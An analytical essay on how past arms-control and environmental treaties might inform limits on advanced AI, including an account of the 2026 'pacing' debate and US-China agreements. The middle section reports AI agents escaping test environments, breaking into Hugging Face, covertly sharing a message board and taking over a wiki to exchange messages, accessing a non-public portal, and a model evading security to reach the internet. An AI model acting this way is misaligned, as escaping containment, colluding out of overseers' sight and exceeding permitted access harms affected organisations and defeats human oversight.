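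The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 brought the United States and the Soviet Union close to nuclear war and made both leaders keener on a test ban treaty, but it did not resolve their dispute over inspectors. They avoided the dispute by leaving out underground tests, the only kind that required inspections. The United States had suggested such a limited ban several times since 1959. Khrushchev accepted the idea in July 1963, and negotiators in Moscow finished the text in ten days. Besides fearing war, the United States hoped the treaty would put pressure on China, which was about to become a nuclear power.

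The Partial Test Ban Treaty greatly reduced fallout, but Kimball and Boese (2003), in *Limited Test Ban Treaty Turns 50*, describe two ways it fell short. Kennedy had won over the American military chiefs by promising extensive underground testing and more money for the weapons laboratories, so the development of new weapons continued. The public also put less pressure on governments to go further once the most visible part of the arms race had ended. Negotiators did not complete a ban on all tests until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

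The treaty was close to adequate on fallout, but it did very little about nuclear war, the danger the missile crisis had made vivid. Governments could respond to alarm about AI in the same way, by banning the uses that upset voters most while companies keep building more capable systems out of public view.

### A treaty without inspectors

On paper, the Biological Weapons Convention is much stronger. It bans developing and producing biological weapons, and it was the first treaty to outlaw a whole class of weapons of mass destruction. No disaster prompted it. Leitenberg recounts in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that the United States unexpectedly announced in November 1969 that it was ending its own programme. Britain, which had also given up its programme, had already proposed a treaty covering only biological weapons. The Soviet Union opposed this proposal until 1971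 and signed the convention in 1972.

The treaty therefore required the United States to give up something it had already decided it didn't need. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, the Soviet Union, instead of giving anything up, was beginning a massive expansion of its programme just as it signed, and the programme became by far the largest in history. The treaty provided no inspectors who might have discovered this. A presentation from the University of Maryland (2013) names Vladimir Pasechnik, the head of a leading Soviet weapons institute, as the first major defector from the programme. He left in October 1989, more than 17 years after the treaty opened for signature.

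Soviet leaders may have cheated partly because they thought the Americans were cheating too. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) reports on a history of the programme by Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, who argue that Soviet officials seem to have increased production of an anthrax weapon because they wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. American intelligence may have encouraged this mistake by spreading false stories about secret American weapons.

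If so, inspections could have helped by making Soviet cheating harder to hide and by showing Soviet leaders that the Americans had really stopped. The second benefit matters most in a trust dilemma. But the scale of the Soviet programme suggests that its leaders also wanted the weapons for their own sake, and reassurance would not have changed that.

### When restraint is cheap

The Montreal Protocol is the clearest success of the four. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland proposed that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) were destroying the ozone layer, which protects people from ultraviolet light. CFCs were then common in refrigerators and spray cans, and manufacturers resisted regulation for a decade. In 1985 scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica, and two years later governments agreed to limit the chemicals. Every country has since joined the protocol,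 and the world has phased out 98% of ozone-depleting substances compared with 1990 levels.

The newsletter theoptionspace, in a study of warning shots and international agreements, argues that the ozone hole had such an effect because nearly everything else needed for an agreement was already in place. The UN Environment Programme had built a framework for negotiations. The chemical company DuPont had developed profitable substitutes, which turned it from an opponent of regulation into a supporter. The treaty probably also influenced DuPont, since the company did not announce until 1988 that it would stop making CFCs, and restrictions on them created a market for the substitutes.

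The treaty's design also helped. Its first limits were modest, and members tightened them later. A fund paid for developing countries to switch. Members restricted trade in the chemicals with countries outside the treaty, so staying out became less attractive as more countries joined. Barrett's model, in which voluntary treaties stay small, has no such trade penalty.

Above all, the ban on CFCs required people to give up very little. Their refrigerators still worked with substitutes, so even people who thought the danger was modest had little reason to accept it. Superintelligence has no such substitute for someone who hopes it will cure ageing or win a war. But if safer, specialised AI systems could provide most of the medical benefits, a ban on superintelligence would become more like the ban on CFCs. People who want such a ban therefore have a good reason to support developing those systems.

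### The fear that a bomb could ignite the air

People often cite the Manhattan Project as a case of scientists knowingly risking everyone's lives. In the summer of 1942, Edward Teller raised the possibility that an atomic explosion might heat the air enough to make its nitrogen nuclei fuse. If each reaction released enough energy to start others, the reaction could spread through the whole atmosphere. Oppenheimer took the problem to Arthur Compton, who directed much of the project's physics. Meanwhile, Hans Bethe checked Teller's figures and soon found that their assumptions were wrong.

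In a 1959 magazine article based on an interview with Compton, the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that he would have stopped the project if the chance of disaster had been more than about three in a million, and that the calculated chance was slightly lower.

The evidence for this is weak. Buck was writing 17 years after the event. Compton gives no number in his 1956 memoir. He writes that the physicists had to reach a firm conclusion that a bomb could not ignite the air or the sea, and that otherwise nobody should ever build one. Bethe later insisted that ignition was impossible and that no probability had been involved. The physicists calculated whether a reaction could sustain itself, which doesn't naturally produce a probability such as three in a million.

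The best-known technical document, Los Alamos report LA-602, can't settle the matter either, because it is dated August 1946, 13 months after the first test. In it, Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller compared the energy that fusing nitrogen would release with the energy that the hot air would lose as radiation. They found that the losses were always greater, even if nitrogen reacted very easily. At the most dangerous temperature, the losses were still about 1.6 times the energy released, and no bomb then under consideration could have heated enough air to that temperature. The report also called for more research.

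The record supports only the claim that a few physicists took a possible global catastrophe seriously, studied it and went ahead when they were satisfied that it would not happen. That is far from accepting a 10% chance of extinction. They could still have been wrong. In 1954 the designers of the Bravo test expected about six megatons and got fifteen, because they had misjudged how one of the bomb's ingredients would react.

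Even if Buck's figure is right, Compton was cautious. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1942, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. The Second World War killed about 60 million people in six years, or about 27,000 a day. Someone who counted only the people then alive and thought the bomb would shorten the war by one day could have accepted a risk of 12 in a million. The cut-offs that Jones calculated for AI, mostly several per cent or more, are thousands of times higher than Compton's.

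Nobody consulted the rest of the world, which did not know about the bomb, let alone the fear that it might ignite the atmosphere. Häggström makes a similar complaint about AI companies. But the physicists had a well-understood theory that let them rule the disaster out, and no such theory yet exists for superintelligence.

### From warning to treaty

Besides the ozone hole, theoptionspace studied the Covid-19 pandemic and the nuclear accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. It chose events that are well documented, that people often mention in debates about AI, and that led to different amounts of cooperation. It interpreted them using the political scientist John Kingdon's theory that policy changes when an undeniable problem, a workable solution and favourable politics coincide.

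The 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania led about 140,000 people to leave their homes but produced no treaty. Hardly any radiation escaped, and the United States could correct its own regulations. After Chernobyl in 1986, radiation spread across Europe, and within five months governments had agreed on two binding conventions. The International Atomic Energy Agency already had the experts and lawyers to draft them, and the Soviet Union was a member. Covid-19 did far more harm than either accident, but the resulting pandemic agreement took more than three years to negotiate. Nobody has direct power under the agreement to enforce it, and the United States has not joined.

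From these cases, the study derives five conditions that make an agreement more likely after a warning: capable existing institutions, a clear cause, harm that crosses borders, political interests that favour cooperation, and solutions that are ready to use. It presents these conditions as a rough guide, not a way to predict outcomes.

The condition about political interests is the hardest to learn from, because it nearly amounts to the claim that governments agree when they want to. Counting any treaty as a success also hides large differences between them. The Chernobyl conventions require countries to warn one another of nuclear accidents, and they provide for help afterwards. They don't limit reactor construction, which may be one reason governments accepted them so quickly. Of the agreements discussed here, only the Montreal Protocol clearly got countries to give up most of a dangerous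 activity and comply with what they had agreed.

Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance*, a paper from the British policy institute Chatham House, argue that binding international limits on AI are close to impossible at present because the United States doesn't want to restrain its own industry and China can't accept inspections that would expose its models. They think rapid progress may therefore have to wait until a crisis makes inaction unacceptable. They don't want such a crisis, but they urge governments to prepare draft treaties and emergency powers in case one comes.

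Their best example is the financial crisis of 2007–08. It hurt all the major economies at once, experts understood how it had spread, and central banks already had the power to respond. Stricter international rules for banks followed. By contrast, the WannaCry cyberattack of 2017 infected more than 200,000 computers in 100 countries within a day, but led to reforms in Britain and very little international regulation. Their cautionary example is Covid-19, where the response failed partly because governments disagreed about where the virus had come from and whom to blame.

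The two studies are compatible, since a crisis could be necessary for an agreement without being enough to produce one. But Wilkinson and colleagues' three case studies are all crises, so they can't show that agreements need one. The Biological Weapons Convention did not follow a disaster, and theoptionspace mentions that governments negotiated treaties on Antarctica and outer space before any major disaster there. However, the United States had already given up biological weapons, and few countries could then exploit Antarctica or space. It therefore seems more plausible that governments rarely give up something they greatly value until a crisis forces them to, which is a narrower version of the Chatham House claim.

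Waiting for a crisis is a poor plan for superintelligence even if that is true. The most persuasive event would be a serious loss of control, which people might not survive. A smaller incident might hurt only one country, or governments might dispute its cause, as they did with Covid-19. Preparing a treaty in advance is useful in any case. American officials had a draft amendment to the Montreal Protocol ready years before governments agreed in 2016 to phase down another group of chemicals, which sped up the final negotiations.

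### What a few cases can show about AI

We can't estimate from these cases how likely an AI agreement is. Five conditions, each present or absent, can combine in 32 ways, but theoptionspace has only four main cases. Its researchers also knew each outcome before they looked for explanations. People remember Chernobyl and the ozone hole partly because agreements followed, and both studies leave out many alarms that led to no agreement.

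A single case can still refute a general rule. Covid-19 shows that a shared and obvious disaster doesn't always bring governments together. We can also learn from cases why people acted as they did, and Zaidi and Dafoe recommend using the history of the Baruch Plan this way. Khrushchev's explanation of why he kept inspectors out is useful evidence about arms control even though it comes from one negotiation.

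How well these lessons apply to AI depends on how it differs from the older technologies. One difference is its commercial value. Nobody knew in 1946 whether atomic energy would ever make money, but the largest technology companies are spending well over $500 billion on AI infrastructure and other capital projects in 2026 alone. AI's military value may also have no natural limit. Once a nuclear power can retaliate after any attack, more warheads add little, so it can more easily accept a limit on their number. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which making AI more capable would stop being useful.

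Another difference is that governments built the atomic bomb, while companies build most advanced AI and know far more about it than their regulators. In 2023 Britain gave its AI Safety Institute £100 million for two years, which Wilkinson and colleagues say is less than the major laboratories spend in a week. Companies that expect to profit from superintelligence have no reason to change sides as DuPont did. But a government may find it easier to restrain a company than its own generals, whose support Kennedy had to win by agreeing to more weapons tests.

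AI may also leave much less time to reach an agreement. Thirteen years passed between the first warning about CFCs and the Montreal Protocol, and nearly five between the start of the test ban talks and a partial treaty. Scher and colleagues estimated the American lead over China in AI at about six months. Of the agreements discussed here, only the modest Chernobyl conventions took so little time.

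It is harder to judge how easily a country could conceal AI development. A country can detect a nuclear explosion in the atmosphere from far away, but not a training run. In this respect AI is more like biology. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Russia Biological Overview* notes that the facilities and skills behind ordinary medicine could also serve a weapons programme. But advanced AI needs large numbers of specialised chips, which inspectors could track. In 1946, planners similarly hoped to control the bomb by controlling uranium, which they believed to be rare. By the 1950s prospectors had found so much of it that, as Summerscales notes, controlling the mines was no longer workable. Limits on chips could likewise fail if AI systems come to need fewer of them.

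## The alarm of 2026 and the agreements that followed

Between July and November 2026, many of the people who build advanced AI called for slowing its development, and the United States and China reached two agreements on it. Neither agreement limits how capable an AI system may become or how quickly anyone may build one. Leaders explained their positions in public throughout this period, and their statements are some evidence of why no limit followed, though politicians and executives don't always give their real reasons.

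### From a staff letter to a call for slower progress

In July, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement called *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). Its 1,386 signers include Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that companies might soon automate AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the systems. They asked the US government to back international work on ways to control the speed of automated AI research, so that slowing down would be possible later, but they did not yet ask anyone to slow down. According to CBS News' *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development*, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was among the AI leaders who said they supported pacing.

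The signers also wrote that nobody was slowing down already because each company and country is under intense competitive pressure not to do so alone. Ilya Sutskever, who runs the company Safe Superintelligence, added that pacing would work only if countries did it together, and that doing it badly could make things worse.

That summer, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) repeatedly escaped from OpenAI's test environments. In the best-known case, they broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test of their hacking ability. The blogger thezvi wrote in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that the models OpenAI was training had for months all been able to use what amounted to a shared message board, and that OpenAI found this out only after the break-in. *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation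 Forethought, lists several other incidents, including agents taking over a German software wiki to exchange messages and getting into a non-public Medicare statistics portal. OpenAI has since notified more than 100 organisations that its agents may have misbehaved on their systems.

These incidents did little harm but served as warnings. In early September the researcher Jacob Coxon, who had previously worked at OpenAI, resigned from Anthropic and accused both companies of racing ahead recklessly. Days later, Altman told OpenAI's staff that the company was open to slowing down, perhaps together with other laboratories, according to The News International's *Why Sam Altman is suddenly talking about slowing down AI?* (2026).

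On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for AI companies to improve their models more slowly. One reason was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The other was that the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked together with a devotion that alarmed Amodei. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents with similar aims could take over the entire internet.

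Amodei proposed three steps. First, companies would give outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Then companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed only to the first step. Amodei also said that limiting the rate of progress did not mean halting it.

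Altman replied the same day that OpenAI would match the commitment on evaluators (Constantin, *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, 2026). The next day he wrote, "No amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness". He accepted that the shift towards safety would have drawbacks but thought it worthwhile (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman Voices Support for ‘Pacing’ AI Development*, 2026). Elon Musk also backed a slowdown.

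### How the two governments responded

American political leaders were much less receptive. Trump told reporters that month that "Whoever wins with AI wins" (ABC News, *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?*, 2026). On 15 September Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, said that a moratorium on AI development would lose America its edge over China, and that AI companies could regulate themselves. Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, said the laboratories should answer for what they create, but that staying ahead of China was important.

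Chinese commentators thought both American camps wanted the same thing. In *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, an article in the state-run Global Times, Qi (2026) quotes several who saw the calls for a slowdown as an attempt to contain China. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, argued that American companies were nervous because Chinese models were improving fast, and predicted that none of them would actually slow down. A Foreign Ministry spokesman said that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" would only hinder sound global governance.

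Xi Jinping was more conciliatory when he visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. He said the two countries should ensure that AI is "always under human control".

### What the two countries agreed

Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives China's official list of results from the visit. AI is the seventh item. The two sides agreed to set up a dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits related to AI" and a communication channel for AI incidents. The next exchange is planned for November. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two sides did not make clear which incidents would count or what each would have to tell the other.

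On 10 November Bessent said he expected the dialogue to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen, China, on 19 November. The next day, Bessent announced that they had agreed on human involvement in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) quotes him describing the agreement in two ways. In one version, people must always be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes. In the other, a person must be involved before either country launches a major military operation. An AI system that chose its own targets during an operation that a general had ordered would break the first rule but might satisfy the second.

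Even the stricter version restricts only how armed forces use AI, so it would do nothing to stop a company from losing control of a system it was training. The two governments have not announced any limit on the size of training runs or the capabilities of models, and have not agreed to inspections or a common safety standard that models must meet before release.

Meanwhile, on 16 November, three days before Trump met Xi, the US Commerce Department further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Bessent said American laboratories had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models.

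### What the companies promised

On 29 September, four days after the Washington summit ended, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. ("Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI in general.) *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes the accord as a deliberately undemanding one-page document that calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent oversight by company boards. Trump called it "morally binding". David Sacks, his adviser on AI, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, while Amodei called the accord only "a start".

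Firmer promises came on 30 November. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposed legislation with mandatory testing and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. As a first step, Anthropic postponed the start of training its next model from November to January at the earliest. It also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to improve later ones, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Later that day, Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, proposed limits, which could rise as safety measures improve, on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. In the same post, they called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI", according to Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

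| Date (2026) | Who | Agreement, promise or proposal | Effect on the pace of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 September | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Access for outside evaluators | None directly |
| 25 September | United States and China | Dialogue and incident channel | None |
| 29 September | Six American companies | Voluntary controls and audits | None directly |
| 19 November | United States and China | Human involvement in major military decisions | None |
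| 30 November | Anthropic | Delay of at least six weeks, and a 14-day wait for later models | Some, while Anthropic chooses to keep to it |
| 30 November | OpenAI | Proposed limits on superintelligence | None yet |

OpenAI had also stopped work for safety reasons, but only after something had gone wrong. In September it delayed training its most powerful models because one of them had got around security measures and reached the internet without permission. It also cancelled a release that month.

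Companies still released new models quickly. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and by 18 November Google DeepMind had released four models in seven weeks, according to the testing company Artificial Analysis. These releases didn't break any of the promises in the table, because none restricts how often a company may release a model.

The best evidence about the pace of AI progress inside a company comes from METR, a nonprofit organisation that evaluates AI systems. Anthropic let METR see internal data and interview staff. According to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026), METR estimated in early November that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR's researchers thought that help from AI explained much of the increase.

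METR was assessing Anthropic's work up to October, when the company had promised access for evaluators but had not promised to slow down, so the finding doesn't show that Anthropic broke its word. It does show that two months of talk about pacing had not stopped one of the companies most committed to it from moving far faster than before. METR also said that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers speed up. Coe and Vaynman described the same problem in arms inspection, and here it arose even though Anthropic had invited the evaluators in.

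Anthropic's new waiting period is unlikely to offset much of the acceleration. Suppose that every 13 weeks the company trains a model that advances the frontier, and that the wait delays all later work by the full two weeks. Its rate of progress would fall by 13%, from twice the previous year's rate to about 1.7 times that rate. The actual reduction would probably be smaller, because researchers can keep working with older models while they wait.

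The six-week delay is more substantial. Amodei says American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. Six weeks is 12% to 23% of a 6-to-12-month lead. He also says Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January.

### Leaders who believe the danger is real

The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI have plainly understood the warnings, so their companies are the best test of what happens when people grasp the danger. Bargaining failure explains much of the companies' behaviour. Amodei's second and third steps both depend on rivals. American competition law is another obstacle, because companies that agreed together to slow down might be breaking it, and Amodei has asked for a waiver.

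In *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?*, an interview published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Leicht and Singer (2026) discuss what an agreement to slow development would still require. The companies would need to agree on what counts as a proper pace, which could mean limiting capabilities or the computing power they devote to research. They would also need a way to check compliance and a government willing to bind anyone who refused to join. Leicht warns that if even one major developer defects, almost as much risk remains.

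The companies slowed down a little without an agreement, which shouldn't happen in a strict prisoner's dilemma. The delay may have been too short to change who wins. Amodei has another explanation, which he calls a race to the top. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he encourages them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says rivals then become more interested in it. If caution attracts staff and customers, a company gains less than it seems to from racing while others slow down.

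Share prices offer mixed evidence on whether investors punish caution. 凤凰网's *奥特曼：控制AI开发不等于停止 美国竞争压力再大也不能鲁莽行事* (2026), a Chinese news report, says that shares in SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell by 13% on the Monday after the September calls for a slowdown. But Anthropic's shares rose by nearly 16% on the day it announced its delay. Share prices have many causes, so two days of trading prove little.

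Amodei is also an example of informed acceptance of risk. He believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, and he writes that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. In his second essay, he calls a pause in AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His position would be an example of bargaining failure if he thought a pause was only infeasible, but he also thinks it undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might build AI first and partly because the benefits are so great. An effective treaty would remove the worry about authoritarian states, but he would still want the benefits.

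His third reason is that he thinks companies can build AI safely. He objects to treating the risk as a dice roll with fixed odds, since developers can change the odds by being careful, and he says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. So he accepts a risk that he expects to make very small, which is much easier to accept than a 25% chance of disaster.

In Bostrom's model, if the risk of extinction starts at 25%, the average person does best by waiting nearly three years, whether research removes 10% or 50% of the remaining risk each year. Amodei hopes that slowing down could gain an extra year or two, which is fairly close, but Anthropic has taken only six weeks on its own. Amodei therefore seems to accept the risk of building superintelligence eventually, while bargaining failure keeps him from getting the slower approach he prefers.

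Investors in Anthropic faced a similar choice. In a leaked prospectus, the company warned that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and in November it raised $81 billion in the largest initial share sale on record. Some buyers may have seen the warning as a legal precaution. Others may have believed it and bought anyway, because one investor's refusal would hardly have reduced the danger.

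### Why Washington did not seek a limit

The simplest explanation for American policy is that the president doesn't believe the warnings. According to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026), Trump has repeatedly dismissed fears that AI could threaten humanity. A leader who thinks the risk is tiny will race just as readily as one who thinks a serious risk is worth taking, but only the second has knowingly accepted a serious risk.

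Trump may be more afraid of AI than he seems, because a negotiator can, according to bargaining theory, get better terms by seeming unafraid. His agreement to an incident channel suggests that he takes some dangers seriously, but a person can worry about hacking by AI agents without thinking that AI might kill everyone. Trump has also said much the same thing about AI risk to many audiences and acted accordingly, so it seems likelier that he means it.

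If so, 2026 is weak evidence about what governments do once they understand the danger, because one of the two governments that mattered most did not accept that there was much danger. Krueger, who blames government inaction on inattention and poor understanding, could reasonably cite the year as support for his view. It would count against his view if Trump became convinced of the danger and still refused a limit.

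Other American leaders gave reasons that fit bargaining failure better. Johnson objected to a moratorium because America would lose its edge over China, and an enforceable treaty binding both countries would address that objection. However, he also said that AI companies could regulate themselves, which would be a strange view to hold if he thought they might cause human extinction. Trump said in September that he was reluctant to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. That sounds like a fear of falling behind, which a joint limit could address by keeping America ahead. But someone who wants leadership for the benefits of more powerful AI would still reject the limit.

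Domestic interests may also matter. About two-thirds of Americans thought AI was developing too fast, yet the White House accord left the companies to police themselves. Money may be one reason. By late September, OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, and Anthropic's prospectus described a path to more than $2 trillion. Trump also has a personal stake, as Basu reports that he increasingly treats American dominance in AI as central to his legacy.

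But it is only partly true that the industry blocks regulation against the public's wishes. Amodei and Altman have both asked for federal rules, and Amodei wants states to remain free to pass stricter ones, though Leicht notes that other parts of the industry are not on board. Probably more important, few voters put AI first when they choose a candidate.

Events may soon help distinguish between these explanations. Lotz reports that the balance of power in Washington is about to shift and that calls for new restrictions are growing. If the new Congress passed binding limits while China remained unrestrained, fear of China would look much less decisive than it does now. If members who say they fear AI still voted against limits because of China, bargaining failure would look more important.

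### Why Beijing did not

From Beijing, the American proposals looked like a request that China stay behind in AI. Amodei's September essay came with calls for stricter controls on chip exports and for action against Chinese companies accused of distillation, or training their models on the outputs of American ones. His second essay again combined coordination on safety with "holding the line on export controls". He may be right to want both. But a Chinese official who read the essays would have noticed that Amodei was warning of the danger while also wanting China to have fewer chips.

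Models of warnings predict this distrust, which recalls Soviet suspicion of the Baruch Plan. Ma's view that American companies want others to slow down "while they keep running" is wrong about Anthropic's latest delay, but nobody could yet verify the offer he dismissed.

Singer thinks Beijing's position may change once Chinese companies see evidence of catastrophic risk in their own models. This seems right, but the race would probably be close by then, and the race models suggest that both sides are most tempted to cut corners in a close race.

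It is harder to say whether China's leaders have knowingly accepted the risk. Xi's remark about human control is compatible with almost any policy, and commentators in a state-run newspaper may not share the leadership's private views. Sarah Kreps, a political scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that both have declared AI valuable for global competition, which makes bold joint action very difficult. Her description fits either bargaining failure or informed acceptance.

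The failure to agree on a limit was a bargaining failure only if both governments preferred some joint limit to the race. Neither is publicly known to have proposed one. But as Fearon points out, states may not propose agreements they think nobody can enforce, so the lack of a proposal doesn't show that they didn't want a limit. In one conceivable bargain, China would accept inspections and limits in return for access to better chips. Washington moved in the opposite direction in November, and Bessent noted that China was ordering few even of the H200 chips it was allowed to buy, while it tried to develop its own. Access to better chips may therefore be worth less to Beijing than it once was.

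### Whether America could slow down alone

If a treaty is out of reach, the United States might still slow its own companies, for example by limiting the computing power that goes into frontier research while people continue to use existing AI. Parrack assumes this would be safer and asks whether the country could do it without losing its advantage over China. He thinks it probably could, because America's real advantage is a lead of several years in computing power rather than a few months in research.

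He estimates that the United States has about nine times as much computing power for AI as China. A leading American laboratory has about 3.5 times as much as its Chinese counterpart, which might let it do research 1.9 times as fast if their models were equally capable. On these figures, the American laboratory could match its counterpart's speed with 29% of its computing power and use the rest for safety, security and customers.

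The advantage is even larger in running AI systems. Suppose China used half of its computing power for research and the United States matched that amount. For every unit of computing power China had left to run AI systems, the United States would have 17. Parrack thinks this would allow the United States to field several AI defenders against every Chinese attacker.

He adds that pacing might not slow America down. Failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks or months, and a steadier pace might avoid such setbacks. It would also give laboratories time to improve their security. A lead is worth little if a rival can steal the model weights, and Parrack says the laboratories are not on course to withstand an attack by a determined state.

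The claim that caution may have no competitive downside seems too optimistic. Amodei and Altman both say that slowing down has one, and if it didn't, companies would hardly need a law to make them slow down. The argument about computing power is stronger because it holds even if pacing reduces the lead somewhat.

Parrack considers three ways it might fail. One is that China might pool its computing power while America could not. His own figures suggest this is a serious problem. If four Chinese companies, each the size of the one in his example, combined their chips, they would have slightly more computing power than the leading American laboratory. American companies could respond by pooling theirs, but competition law might prevent this unless the government helped.

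Export controls might also fail while America was going slowly, which would shrink its lead in computing power and leave it less room for caution. Bessent thinks China is probably many years behind in chips, though he said so while defending his own government's policy. Chip controls are awkward for anyone who wants an agreement, because they make it easier for America to slow down alone but also give China a reason to see a joint slowdown as a trap.

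Finally, America might lose its lead by accident. To make this less likely, Parrack suggests setting American research spending at perhaps twice China's and putting the remaining computing power into safety and security. America would still pull ahead, though more slowly than it could.

If American companies slowed to the Chinese pace, the world would still approach the danger at that pace, and no one would be protected from a superintelligence built in China. Slower American progress might slow China too, since Chinese companies would have less to copy, and the extra time could be valuable. But Parrack's argument is most useful against the claim that competition with China forces America to take the risk of racing at full speed. If he is right, American leaders who make that claim have more freedom than they admit.

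### How much credit the dialogue deserves

One could reply that a few months is too little time to expect more. The United States and China agreed on a dialogue and an incident channel eight weeks after the employees' statement and less than two weeks after Amodei's first essay. Even the modest conventions on nuclear accidents that followed Chernobyl took five months. According to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), the September summit produced no major breakthroughs, but some analysts considered the small steps important. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing research institute, thought regular contact between officials could make stability less dependent on the two presidents.

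The channel could be useful in the kind of crisis that RAND's exercises describe, where officials can't tell whether a cyberattack came from a rival government or a rogue AI. A shared understanding of how to test models could also become the basis for inspections. The two countries seem unlikely to reach an adequate agreement without some preparation of this kind.

The dialogue has precedents, though. American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss the risks of AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The agreements of 2026 revived those talks and widened that principle. They came quickly because they required so little. Neither country had to give up any chips or training runs, so the speed of these talks is a poor guide to how long it would take to negotiate a limit on development.

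The talks also have to keep up with the technology. If Amodei's fear is correct, AI agents could become capable of taking over the internet between March and September 2027. Negotiators needed nearly five years to reach the partial test ban. Even if talks on AI took only a fifth of that time, they would last until about September 2027.

Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariff issues still to resolve. They could also use the meeting to decide which AI incidents each side must report and how soon. Neither country would have to slow its AI development to do this.
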